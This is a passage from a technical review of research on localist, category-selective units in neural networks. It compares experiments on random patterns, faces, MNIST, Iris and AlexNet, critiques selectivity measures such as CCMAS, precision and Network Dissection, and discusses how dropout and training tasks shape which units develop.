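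Dropout may also have raised the counts by prolonging learning. Without it, the error shrinks towards zero once the network has learned the task, and the weights almost stop changing. Dropping 90% of the hidden units at each step continues to cause errors that change the weights, so more units may reach a gap of .05 within the 45,000 epochs. Counting every unit with a gap above zero would help show whether dropout creates new localist units or widens the gaps of existing ones.

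## The number and regularity of the categories

Gale and colleagues' networks always sorted their inputs into ten classes, and the members of each class shared a block of active inputs. Other tasks have more categories, or irregular ones whose members have little in common. Most of the experiments suggest that irregular categories make localist units less likely to emerge, the opposite of what psychologists had long expected.

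### Why theorists expected arbitrary mappings to need localist units

A mapping from inputs to outputs is systematic if similar inputs have similar outputs, and arbitrary if they do not. The mapping from English spelling to pronunciation is mostly systematic. For example, *hint*, *mint* and *tint* rhyme, although *pint* does not rhyme with them. The mapping from faces to names is mostly arbitrary, because people who look alike rarely have the same name.

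The overlapping patterns of a distributed code help a reader pronounce an unfamiliar word ending in *-int*, but they also make it harder to learn different names for two similar faces. Vankov and Bowers cite several theories that call for more selective codes. The theory that the hippocampus relies on sparse, selective codes goes back to Marr in 1971. Coltheart and colleagues argued in 2001 that localist word units help readers pronounce exceptions like *pint*. Farah suggested in 1990 that linking objects to their names takes more selective codes than linking them to their meanings, which could explain why some patients with brain damage lose the names of fruits and vegetables in particular.

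Vankov and Bowers extend this argument, suggesting that when similar inputs need very different outputs, it may help to give them hidden patterns with no overlap, and that localist units are the most efficient way to do so. The link between non-overlapping patterns and localist units is even closer for sigmoid units and ReLUs. Their activations cannot be negative, so two patterns have no overlap only if no unit is active for both. But a network can produce the correct outputs with far less separation, as long as its output weights can distinguish the patterns. For example, the 1986 network that mapped 20 spellings to unrelated meanings used a distributed code.

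### Random patterns and photographs of faces

Vankov and Bowers tested the idea in feed-forward networks with one layer of sigmoid hidden units. Each target output was a random pattern over 50 output units, with half of them on. They looked for units with a B-sel above .5, then lowered the threshold to .3.

| Task | Inputs | Localist units |
|---|---|---|
| Each random pattern has its own answer | 100, 500 or 1,000 binary patterns | 0 |
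| Ten related patterns share an answer | 500 patterns in 50 categories | 0 |
| Each photograph has its own answer | 400 photographs of faces | 0 |
| All photographs of a person share an answer | the same 400 photographs | 6 on average |

The most arbitrary task used unrelated random patterns. The researchers combined three training set sizes, three hidden layer sizes and four input densities (20% to 80% of input units on), and trained ten networks in each of the 36 conditions. Learning 1,000 pairs took about three and a half times as many trials as learning 100, but no unit reached .3 in any condition.

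The researchers varied how similar the patterns were within and between the 50 categories. Each input was −1 or 1. Two members of a category agreed on about 90% of inputs in the most similar version and about 60% in the least similar, and similarity between categories varied over the same range. When members agreed on 90% of inputs and different categories on only 60%, no hidden unit separated a category by a margin of .3, although a unit could easily have done so by comparing each input with that of the category's typical member.

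The photographs showed 40 people from ten views each, although the paper's discussion mentions 20 people. Each photograph was 45 by 37 pixels, with continuous grey values. When every photograph had its own answer, training took 130,000 trials and produced no localist units. When all photographs of a person shared an answer, training took 23,000 trials and some units each came to respond to one person. In the run the paper illustrates, 16 of the 500 hidden units had a B-sel above .3, and Martin counts nine of them above .5.

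Localist units appeared in the less arbitrary of the two face tasks, in which similar photographs shared an answer. Bowers asked whether the shared answers or the images were responsible. The images alone are not enough, since they produced no localist units when each had its own answer. Shared answers alone are not enough either, since random patterns that shared answers produced none. Continuous inputs are also not enough, because both face tasks had them.

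The results may have differed because some people's photographs were unusually distinctive. The 16 units covered only ten of the 40 people, with four units for one person and three for another. Martin suggests that hairstyle, glasses or skin tone could have made these people's photographs distinctive. Randomly generated categories are all about equally distinctive, so none would have this advantage. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Vankov and Bowers wrote that they had no good intuition about why the results differed.

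### Classes with controlled similarity

A count of zero in every condition cannot show whether irregular categories make units slightly more or less selective, so Martin repeated the category experiment using maximum informedness, a measure that also detects partial selectivity. The new data had one-hot outputs and ten classes of 50 inputs instead of 50 classes of ten.

Martin measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two input patterns. For binary patterns with the same number of ones, the cosine is the fraction of ones they have in common. The table gives the results for 1,080 networks, all of which learned to classify every input correctly.

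| Similarity within classes | Similarity between classes | Training epochs | Mean maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| .85 | .5 | 306 | .81 |
| .73 | .5 | 323 | .74 |
| .85 | .73 | 356 | .73 |
| .85 | .85 | 435 | .65 |
| .73 | .73 | 386 | .63 |
| .5 | .5 | 377 | .58 |

Units were more selective when members of a class resembled each other more than they resembled other inputs. The numbers of classes and examples stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference.

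The data in the last three rows, which Martin calls arbitrary, still had a regular class structure that average similarity does not show. In the binary version of the last row, Martin made each member of a class by flipping 175 bits of a 500-bit prototype, so every member matches its prototype in exactly 325 positions. An input from another class matches that prototype in about 250 positions, with a standard deviation of about 11, so even the closest of 450 such inputs would normally match in fewer than 290. A single hidden unit could therefore separate the class perfectly by counting matches. The scores are consistent with this. A unit whose activations ordered the inputs at random would typically score about .17 for its best class, far below .58. The experiment therefore compares strong regularities with weak ones and does not include a truly arbitrary task.

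In another experiment, some classes in a data set had more similar members than others. The more the members of a class resembled each other compared with other inputs, the more selective the units for that class were, with a rank correlation of .99 across the ten classes. More than a quarter of all units were most selective for the most regular class.

One of these networks had ten ReLUs, nine of them active. Three of these units separated a class perfectly from the others, with gaps of .06, .08 and .15. Four of the ten classes had no unit that was most selective for them. The network still made no errors, so it must have identified those classes from combinations of units that were most selective for other classes.

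### Digits with shuffled labels

Martin also reduced the regularity of a real data set, the MNIST handwritten digits, by shuffling labels, which makes the task arbitrary. In the mildest version, Martin gave each image of a 0 or a 1 one of those two labels at random, so the network had to memorise which images were labelled "0". Other versions shuffled five or eight classes together in the same way. The networks had four hidden layers of ReLUs.

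| Classes shuffled together | Accuracy | Mean maximum informedness | Share of images that activate a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | .50 | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | .45 | 57% |
| 5 | 77% | .42 | 52% |
| 8 | 60% | .29 | 47% |

Selectivity fell as more labels became arbitrary, mainly because units were less selective for the shuffled classes. The three most selective units in the experiment all came from networks with eight shuffled classes, and each was selective for one of the two classes that Martin had not shuffled.

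Part of this decline comes from networks that never learned the labels. With eight shuffled classes, a network that recognised the two intact digits and guessed the rest would be right about 30% of the time. The smallest networks averaged 34%, so they had learned little about the shuffled labels for their hidden units to represent. Only the largest networks, with 500 hidden units, reached 100%.

The scores measure selectivity for the labels, so they could fall even if the units responded as narrowly as before. For example, a unit that responded to every image of a 3 and to nothing else would be a localist unit for the visible digit, but it would score close to zero here because those images are spread over eight labels.

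The last column suggests that units did become narrower in one respect, since each responded to a smaller share of the images. This fits the old expectation better than the informedness scores do, because Marr and others theorized about selectivity for single items, not for classes. Results from the artificial data are mixed. Across whole data sets, units responded to slightly more inputs when the classes were less regular (87% to 89% for the least regular data, against 83% for the most regular). But when regularity varied within one data set, units most selective for the least regular class responded to less than a quarter of inputs, while those most selective for the four most regular classes responded to more than 80%.

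### Digits with a reliable mark

To make the classes more regular, Martin marked the digit images with four bright pixels at the top edge, in a different place for each class. The mark identified the class perfectly. Martin added it to two, five, eight or all ten classes, and every network learned to classify all 10,000 images correctly.

| Classes with a mark | Training epochs | Mean maximum informedness |
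|---|---|---|
| None | 701 | .52 |
| 2 | 631 | .57 |
| 5 | 557 | .60 |
| 8 | 373 | .57 |
| 10 | 281 | .55 |

Units were more selective for classes with a mark than for classes without one. But average selectivity peaked when five classes had marks, which Martin could not explain. Shorter training may have offset the effect of the marks. Training stopped when the error fell below a fixed level, and networks with ten marked classes reached that level in less than half the time taken by networks trained on unmarked digits. If selectivity continues to grow during training, as the gaps in the networks of Gale and colleagues did, the networks with ten marked classes had less time to develop it.

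The marks produced hardly any localist units: only 12 of the 30,231 active units separated a class perfectly, and the largest gap was .19. Yet a localist unit was easy to build, since it needed input from only four pixels that are otherwise almost blank. Localist units were far more common in the networks of Gale and colleagues, which also had a perfectly reliable shared feature. But that feature took up a tenth of the inputs and each class had 50 examples, compared with four pixels out of 784 and about 1,000 examples here. Martin also used one-hot outputs, which had led to very few localist units in the earlier networks too.

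### Objects that nearly have their own filter

Classes of real objects also differ in how selective their units are. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) studied a network with AlexNet's design, trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They tested the 256 filters in its fifth layer on 20 kinds of object from another collection, PASCAL, using each filter's highest activation anywhere in the image.

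Researchers looked for filters that respond strongly to every member of a class and to nothing else, and scored them by average precision. To calculate this score, they ranked images by how strongly they activated the filter, measured the precision at each member of the class, and averaged the results. The score is 1 only if every member of the class activates the filter more than any other object does. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had filters that came close to being dedicated to them.

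The researchers then trained a simple classifier for each class on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by weight, and retrained the classifier on only the top few. The table shows how many filters it needed to reach 50% and 90% of its full score.

| Class | Filters for half the score | Filters for 90% of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
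| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Even for people, one filter fell far short of the full score. The figure for people also overstates how well that filter picks them out, because average precision depends on how common a class is. A filter that responded at random would score roughly the class's share of all objects, and people are the most common class in PASCAL.

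Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the code was mostly distributed. They also found that the 50 most useful filters for one class overlapped little with those for another, and took this as further evidence. But one would also expect little overlap if each class had its own group of fairly selective filters, so the finding does not clearly favour either view.

The study does not explain why bicycles and cats had more selective filters than sofas. Regularity may be part of the reason, but the researchers did not measure how much the members of each class resembled each other. The training categories could also matter. Martin notes that networks trained on ImageNet have many units for dogs and parts of dogs, and that a large share of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A unit for dogs' heads is useful for all of those breeds.

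### Three classes or a thousand

In Martin's comparison of data sets, the most selective units came from networks trained on Iris, which has the fewest classes. Iris consists of four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. MNIST and Fashion, a set of clothing images, both have ten classes and 10,000 test images. Martin trained networks with one or four hidden layers on each data set and analysed those that learned the task.

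| | Iris | MNIST | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean B-sel | .27 | .01 | .01 |
| Mean CCMAS | .76 | .81 | .70 |
| Mean precision | .98 | .78 | .72 |
| Mean maximum informedness | .96 | .68 | .59 |
| Units that separate a class perfectly | 2,800 of 4,194 | 6 of 3,529 | 6 of 1,824 |
| Units with a B-sel above .5 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the Iris units separated a species perfectly, and 99 met the 2014 standard for a localist unit, although these networks processed only one flower at a time. Iris scored highest on every measure except CCMAS, which can be misleadingly high for units that are rarely active.

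The Iris results can't be attributed to the small number of classes, because Iris differs from the other datasets in too many ways. A unit has to separate 50 flowers from 100, instead of about 1,000 images from 9,000, so there are far fewer chances for an exception to close the gap. Each flower has four measurements, while each image has 784 pixels. Martin also tested the Iris networks on flowers they had been trained on, but tested the image networks on new images. Precision has a higher baseline with three classes, since a unit with no preference scores .33 instead of .1.

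Martin suggests that the Iris classes may be more regular. That is plausible, but adding marks to the digits raised maximum informedness by at most .08, while the difference between Iris and MNIST is .28. Regularity would need to have a much larger effect in Iris to account for the whole difference. MNIST and Fashion have the same number of classes and the same image size, but they differ by .06 to .11 on three of the four measures.

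There is a statistical reason to expect fewer localist units with more classes. Suppose a unit's average activations for the different classes follow a bell curve. With three classes, the highest average is typically .85 standard deviations above the next highest. With ten classes the gap is .54, and with 100 it is .36. So with more classes, a unit is less likely to respond much more strongly to one class than to all the others, even if the network learns each class in the same way. Training could strengthen or cancel this effect.

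A limited search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no experiment that varied the number of classes alone. Vankov and Bowers came close by using 100, 500 or 1,000 random patterns, each in effect a category with one member, but they found no localist units with any of these numbers. The word-recall experiments are also a poor guide, because vocabulary size had opposite effects on letter units in the original networks and in Martin's. Park (2022), in *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, varied the number of digit classes in each training batch, but the network still had to learn all ten.

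The effect of the number of classes is hard to isolate, because changing it also changes either the total number of examples or the number per class. Gale and colleagues found more localist units with fewer examples per class, so an experiment would need to hold first one of these quantities constant and then the other. It would also need an output layer of fixed size, since a one-hot code adds a unit for every new class. Gale and colleagues' artificial inputs would be suitable because they have the same number of input units throughout and a shared block of the same size for every class.

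## Looking for localist units in AlexNet, layer by layer

AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a hundred times as many as the small networks of 2018 had to learn. In a 2020 study, Gale and colleagues searched AlexNet's last hidden layers for units dedicated to a single category and found none.

The researchers looked for localist units in three layers of AlexNet. Conv5 is the last of the five convolutional layers and has 256 filters. Fc6 and fc7 are fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. The output layer, fc8, follows them and has one unit for each of the 1,000 categories. Softmax then turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through a trained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. To save time, they analysed a random sample of 233 conv5 filters, 2,738 fc6 units and 2,239 fc7 units.

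None of the 5,210 units was localist, even with no minimum size for the gap. Some of them still looked very selective on other measures. In fc7, 1,487 units (two-thirds of those analysed) had a CCMAS above .9, which means their average activation for one category was more than 19 times their average for everything else. Fourteen fc7 units had a precision above .9, exceeding the .75 that Zhou and colleagues required of an object detector. But the highest recall at perfect precision in any layer was .08.

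A unit could have a high CCMAS without favouring one category. In an earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) also calculated CCMAS for each unit's second-best category. In fc7 the average was .83, compared with .85 for the best category. One unit scored .813 for maypoles and .808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common category among the 100 photographs that activated it most, with 14.

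### The Monarch butterfly unit

The measures can give very different results for the same unit, as they do for unit 1199 in fc6. This unit responds most strongly to Monarch butterflies, and the network correctly classified 1,241 photographs of them.

| Measure | Score | What the score means for this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, top 60 | .98 | 59 of the 60 most activating photographs show Monarchs |
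| Precision, top 100 | .95 | 95 of the top 100 do |
| CCMAS | .92 | The average for Monarchs is 24 times the average for the rest |
| Maximum informedness | .82 | At the best threshold, recall and specificity add up to 1.82 |
| Recall at perfect precision | at most .05 | At most 59 Monarchs rank above every other photograph |
| B-sel | 0 | Monarchs and other photographs overlap |

The last two scores follow from the others. One of the top 60 photographs is not a Monarch, so at most 59 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs can rank above all the non-Monarch ones.

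This unit is a butterfly detector by the precision test, but its activations for Monarchs range from 0 to its maximum of 95, with an average of 39. Seventy-two Monarchs do not activate it at all, and 0 is the most common activation even for this category. A threshold that selects only the 60 photographs with the highest activations includes one false positive but misses 95% of the butterflies.

Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. The unit with the highest recall at perfect precision and the one with the highest maximum informedness (.91) were also most selective for Monarchs. Monarchs seem unusually easy to classify, since the network classified 1,241 of their photographs correctly, compared with an average of 722 per category. This fits Martin's finding that units are more selective for classes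 whose members closely resemble each other.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of over 99% for this unit at the threshold that gives maximum informedness. Their discussion of the result makes clear that this is the share of photographs above the threshold that are not Monarchs. They define the rate as the share of non-Monarch photographs that are above the threshold, but that share can be at most 18%, because the unit's maximum informedness is .82.

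This share depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are. They make up 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs, or .17%, so a unit that ignored the category completely would have a false-alarm share of 99.8%. If *r* is the share of Monarchs above the threshold and *f* is the share of other photographs above it, the false-alarm share is

720,295*f* ÷ (720,295*f* + 1,241*r*)

Since 72 Monarchs have an activation of 0, *r* can be at most .942, so *f* can be at most .942 − .82 = .122. The table uses this maximum *r* and shows what would happen if *f* were lower or if Monarchs were more common.

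| Other photographs above the threshold | Number of false alarms | False-alarm share | False-alarm share if half of all photographs were Monarchs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 87,900 | 98.7% | 11% |
| 5% | 36,000 | 97% | 5% |
| 1% | 7,200 | 86% | 1% |
| .1% | 720 | 38% | .1% |

The top row is the worst case consistent with the unit's other scores, and it is slightly below the reported figure of over 99%. The same problem arises for the unit with a maximum informedness of .91, whose false-alarm share could not exceed about 98%. The published numbers are therefore slightly inconsistent.

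The false-alarm share is high mostly because Monarchs are rare. At least 88% of other photographs fall below the threshold and at least 82% of Monarchs fall above it, so Monarchs are more than seven times as common above the threshold as in the whole collection. Later layers can usefully combine this information with other evidence, but it is far from enough to identify a butterfly. Gale and colleagues propose that a detector should produce more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. To meet this standard, a Monarch unit would have to keep more than 99.8% of other photographs below the threshold.

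### Selectivity from layer to layer

The 2019 version of the study also includes the output layer, before and after softmax. It calculates precision over the top 100 photographs.

| Layer | Mean recall at perfect precision | Mean precision | Mean CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | below .0025 | .10 | .49 |
| fc6 | below .0025 | .12 | .84 |
| fc7 | below .0025 | .15 | .85 |
| fc8, before softmax | about .05 | | |
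| Output after softmax | about .80 | | |

Precision rises steadily through the hidden layers and is well above chance in all of them. A unit with no preference would typically have two photographs of the same category in its top 100. Recall at perfect precision is close to its minimum, which is above zero because the most activating photograph always belongs to some category. For a category of average size, a recall of .0025 amounts to fewer than two photographs.

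The jump at the output comes mostly from softmax and from including only correctly classified photographs. If the network correctly classifies a photograph of a truck, it gives "truck" a higher probability than "goldfinch", so the probability for "goldfinch" must be below .5. Every goldfinch photograph with a "goldfinch" probability above .5 therefore ranks above all photographs of other things. This limit does not apply before softmax, where the goldfinch unit's recall at perfect precision is only .084, compared with .952 after softmax.

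Even the fc8 units, which are each trained to recognize one category, fail the localist test by a wide margin. With more than 700,000 photographs, the test is so strict that a hidden unit could fail it and still have a dedicated role. But the hidden units scored far lower than the fc8 units, so the test's strictness cannot fully explain the result.

In 2018, Gale and colleagues predicted that deep networks would have localist units in their middle and higher layers, but not in a layer next to a one-hot output. As predicted, fc7, which is next to a one-hot output, had no localist units, but conv5 and fc6 had none either. The partial measures go against the prediction, since precision was highest in fc7.

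Martin found a similar pattern in a much smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network had four convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer.

| Layer | Units | Mean CCMAS | Mean precision | Mean maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 32 | .20 | .25 | .21 |
| conv2 | 32 | .09 | .27 | .28 |
| conv3 | 64 | .10 | .29 | .27 |
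| conv4 | 64 | .16 | .34 | .33 |
| fc1 | 512 | .55 | .49 | .38 |

All three measures were highest in the layer next to the one-hot output. No unit separated a category completely, and the highest maximum informedness was .72.

More recent studies suggest that the effect of depth depends on what researchers test the units for. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled units in ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network, and in several vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In both kinds of network, colours were most important in early layers, textures and materials in the middle, and objects towards the end. In *IRIS*, Mohan and Naganoor (2026) tested vision transformers for units that respond to edges at a particular angle. Early and middle layers gained such units during training, while deeper layers lost this selectivity. The training objective mattered more than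 any other factor they examined, and selectivity peaked at similar relative depths in models with the same objective, whatever their size.

The choice of measure also affects how many units count as selective. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four measures of face selectivity to VGG-16, a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Up to 20% of units counted as selective under one measure, a ratio similar to CCMAS, but at most 3% did under the other three. Only the ratio showed a clear rise in selectivity with depth. When the researchers analysed whole filters instead of individual units, a different measure gave the highest proportion, up to 35%.

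### Images that people can recognise

Gale and colleagues also tested a popular way of interpreting units, which is to generate images that activate a unit as strongly as possible and look at them. They made 100 images for each unit and displayed them in a single panel. Then they asked 333 people whether the images in a panel had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, what it was. Five or six people judged each panel.

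| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units tested | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| "Yes" answers | 22% | 21% | 71% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of these, name matches the most activating photograph | 34% | 23% | 95% |
| Of these, name matches the category with the highest CCMAS | 0% | 19% | 95% |

The conv5 matches are based on only about 11 units. People saw dogs in the images generated for one of these units, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its highest CCMAS was for computer monitors. CCMAS and the generated images can disagree because CCMAS depends on a unit's average response, while the images push its activation to an extreme.

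People found the generated images for fc6 no easier to recognise than those for conv5, even though precision and CCMAS were higher in fc6. The method can also miss units with a clear role. Each fc8 unit stands for one category, yet about 40% did not reach 80% "yes" answers. Nobody saw a common object in the images for the "toy store" unit, perhaps because a toy store contains many different things.

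### Buses in other networks

Gale and colleagues examined units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 to check whether newer networks had better detectors. They chose the unit in each network that scored highest for buses on Network Dissection, a method that compares where a unit is active in an image with where an object appears. They then tested these units on ImageNet images of school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses.

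| Network | Trained to recognise | Precision | CCMAS | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | objects | 0 | .52 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet | scenes | .27 | .55 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16 | scenes | .53 | .82 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

All three units responded more to buses on average, but none reached a precision of .75. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, none of the 60 photographs that most activated the unit showed a bus. These results cast doubt on Network Dissection's labels but do not rule out localist units elsewhere in the networks, because the researchers did not survey all the units as they had for AlexNet's layers.

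### One image at a time, or too many units?

Gale and colleagues consider their results consistent with the idea that localist units prevent the superposition catastrophe, because AlexNet has to identify only one image at a time. But they also point out that the recurrent networks with localist units were much smaller than AlexNet, which could instead explain the difference.

Handling one item at a time can't be the whole explanation, because the small networks of 2018 also did this and still developed localist units. Unlike AlexNet, they had a perfectly reliable feature for each class, few examples and a distributed output code. Martin also failed to reproduce the word-list result, which weakens the contrast with recurrent networks.

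*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examined how the number of "Rosetta neurons" changes with network size in vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Rosetta neurons are units whose activations closely match those of a unit in another, independently trained model. Their number grew with the total number of units raised to a power of about .5 to .7. At that rate, a model with ten times as many units has only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so they make up a smaller share of the network.

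Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, while other neurons became less selective. The researchers measured this in OpenCLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text, by having the language model GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most activated each unit shared a single visual feature. This test resembles precision and has the same weakness. AlexNet's butterfly unit would probably pass it, since 59 of the 60 photographs that most activate the unit show the same kind of butterfly.

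Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of units. The model assumes that the usefulness of the *r*th most useful feature is proportional to *r*^(−β), where β is greater than 1. If the network divides its capacity optimally, the number of features with a unit largely to themselves grows as *N*^(1/β), where *N* is the number of units. The observed powers of .5 to .7 correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. In this model, extra units separate the most useful features more cleanly, but most features still share units. A larger network should therefore contain a greater total number of highly selective units, so size alone is unlikely to explain their absence from AlexNet.

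### Does the most selective class suffer most?

Martin used the CIFAR-10 network, which classified 76% of 12,000 test images correctly, to test whether a unit's selectivity indicates its function. Martin lesioned each of the 704 units individually and identified the class most affected in two ways, by the largest drop in a class's accuracy and by the largest share of the new errors. The table shows how often that class was also the one for which the unit was most selective. The range covers the selectivity measures CCMAS, precision and maximum informedness.

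| Worst-hit class | Same as the most selective class | Accuracy of always guessing the most common worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in its own accuracy | 17–20% of units | 48% |
| Largest share of new errors | 28–31% of units | 26% |

A unit's selectivity was a much worse guide by the first method than always naming the same class, and only slightly better than that by the second.

However, most lesions had little effect. In fc1, which contains nearly three-quarters of the units, the class most affected by a lesion lost only about 1% of its correct answers on average, or roughly ten images. With losses this small, chance may largely determine which class is most affected. Silencing the fc1 unit with the highest maximum informedness, .72 for cars, had no significant effect. Others among the layer's 512 units may carry the same information.

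The most damaging lesion, of a unit in conv2, removed 77% of the network's correct answers for deer, although the unit was most selective for horses. It also reduced overall accuracy by 15%, so the unit was important for several classes. To find more specialised units, Martin selected those whose lesion removed more than 5% of one class's correct answers, with more than half of all new errors in that class. Only 36 units, about 5%, met both conditions. The most affected class was also the one the unit was most selective for in 15 of them by maximum informedness, 13 by CCMAS and nine by precision.

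These 36 units were less selective than the network's average, which Martin takes as further evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to function. But fc1 dominates that average, and it is the layer where selectivity is highest and lesions have the least effect. The specialised units that Martin illustrates are all in convolutional layers, mostly conv3 and conv4. The 36 units' selectivity is typical of those two layers or slightly higher, with a mean maximum informedness of .32, compared with .27 in conv3 and .33 in conv4. In one conv4 unit, selectivity did match function. Cars made up 97 of its 100 most activating images, and silencing it removed 15% of the network's correct answers for cars but only 2% overall.

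## Retraining image networks with another task, regulariser or loss

Gale and colleagues examined an already trained AlexNet, so their results cannot show which part of its training kept localist units from emerging. Other researchers have trained convolutional networks in different ways and compared the hidden units that developed. Some counted units that roughly match a visual concept, while others averaged CCMAS over a whole network. Both are much weaker standards than a test for localist units, which these researchers did not look for, but the experiments do show which training conditions make units more or less selective.

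### What counts as a concept detector

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and object parts. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. The method treats each convolutional filter as one unit, and the filter's activations form a map of where in the image it responds.

For each unit, the method finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It marks the regions above that level and compares them with the regions labelled with a concept:

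overlap score = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

The areas are totals over many images. A unit counts as a detector if its best score for any concept is above .04.

The .04 threshold is low. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels and dogs also cover 1,000 pixels. If 77 pixels overlap, the score is 77 ÷ 1,923, or .04. The unit can count as a dog detector even though 92% of its marked area lies outside dogs and it misses 92% of the dog pixels. The best bus and aeroplane detectors in the deepest networks scored above .25, but with equal areas a score of .25 requires an overlap of only 40%. A localist unit for dogs would have to respond more strongly to every picture of a dog than to any other picture. The GoogLeNet bus unit counted as a detector under the .04 threshold, although none of its 60 most activating photographs contained a bus.

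Researchers usually summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten units that detect dogs count as one unique detector.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the study and broke down its results by layer for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The table shows the share of units for which people accepted a written description, so these figures do not depend on the .04 threshold. The last column shows how often people also accepted the method's own label for those units.

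| Layer | Units | Any accepted description | Colour | Texture | Object | Method's label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 59% | 38% | 20% | 2% | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 49% | 18% | 21% | 9% | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 64% | 11% | 17% | 28% | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 67% | 5% | 19% | 33% | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 76% | 5% | 9% | 45% | 71% |

Units for objects become more common with depth, while units for colours become less common. The method is also most reliable in conv5, although people rejected its label for 29% of the conv5 units they could describe. Most comparisons between training conditions use conv5 or its equivalent in other networks.

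### Scenes, objects and tasks without labels

Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's object categories. Many of the detectors are for objects, and Bau and colleagues point out that a scene contains several objects, so a unit for beds, for example, can help to identify both bedrooms and hotel rooms. Gale and colleagues suggested in 2018 that hidden layers develop dedicated units for things the output layer does not already represent. This fits the bed example, since a scene network has no output unit for beds. But the scene and object networks also learned from different photographs, so the categories may not be the only cause.

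The researchers also examined self-supervised networks, which learn from answers contained in the data instead of human labels. One learned to colour grey photographs, another to solve jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, and another to predict the sound accompanying a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, as expected for a network that received only grey images. The sound network had some object detectors, and the researchers suggest that recognising people and cars helps to predict sounds.

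Object detectors can still emerge without human category labels. In the extended study, Zhou and colleagues trained a network to caption photographs, and it developed many object detectors. A caption often names several objects, so recognising them separately is useful for this task too.

Retraining one network on a new task gives more direct evidence because researchers can follow the same units. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. Among those that changed, a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows. The number of unique object detectors fell at first and then rose. When they retrained a scene network on ImageNet, 135 units kept their concept, several others became dog detectors, and the number of unique object detectors slowly fell. ImageNet includes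 many dog breeds, so both results suggest that units come to detect what is useful for the current task. Most of the units that changed still responded to similar shapes, textures or colours, so earlier training also influenced what they came to detect.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units match these concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space do. They rotated the activations of conv5, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256 units.

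A rotation produces mixed units, such as ones that store *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, but it loses no information. The next layer can reverse the rotation to give exactly the same answers.

After a random rotation, conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations produced smaller reductions. The extended study repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and on an ImageNet network, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers of a scene network without reversing the rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation.

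Training therefore aligned concepts with individual units much more often than chance would, even though the network could do the task almost as well without this alignment. One likely reason is that the ReLU function acts on each unit separately, so a unit's own axis differs from other directions. The .04 threshold is also lenient, since random mixtures of 256 units still matched a fifth as many concepts as the original units.

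### Dropout, batch normalisation and width

To compare training methods, Bau and colleagues used the same AlexNet design and scene photographs throughout. They trained the standard version several times from different initial weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time, so differences between methods are less likely to be due to the initial weights.

The standard version used dropout in its fully connected layers. Without it, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%, and conv5 had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. This seems to suggest that dropout in the fully connected layers encourages object detectors in conv5. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) later also switched off half of the conv5 filters at each training step. The number of interpretable units in conv5 then fell sharply, and accuracy fell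 by about 2%.

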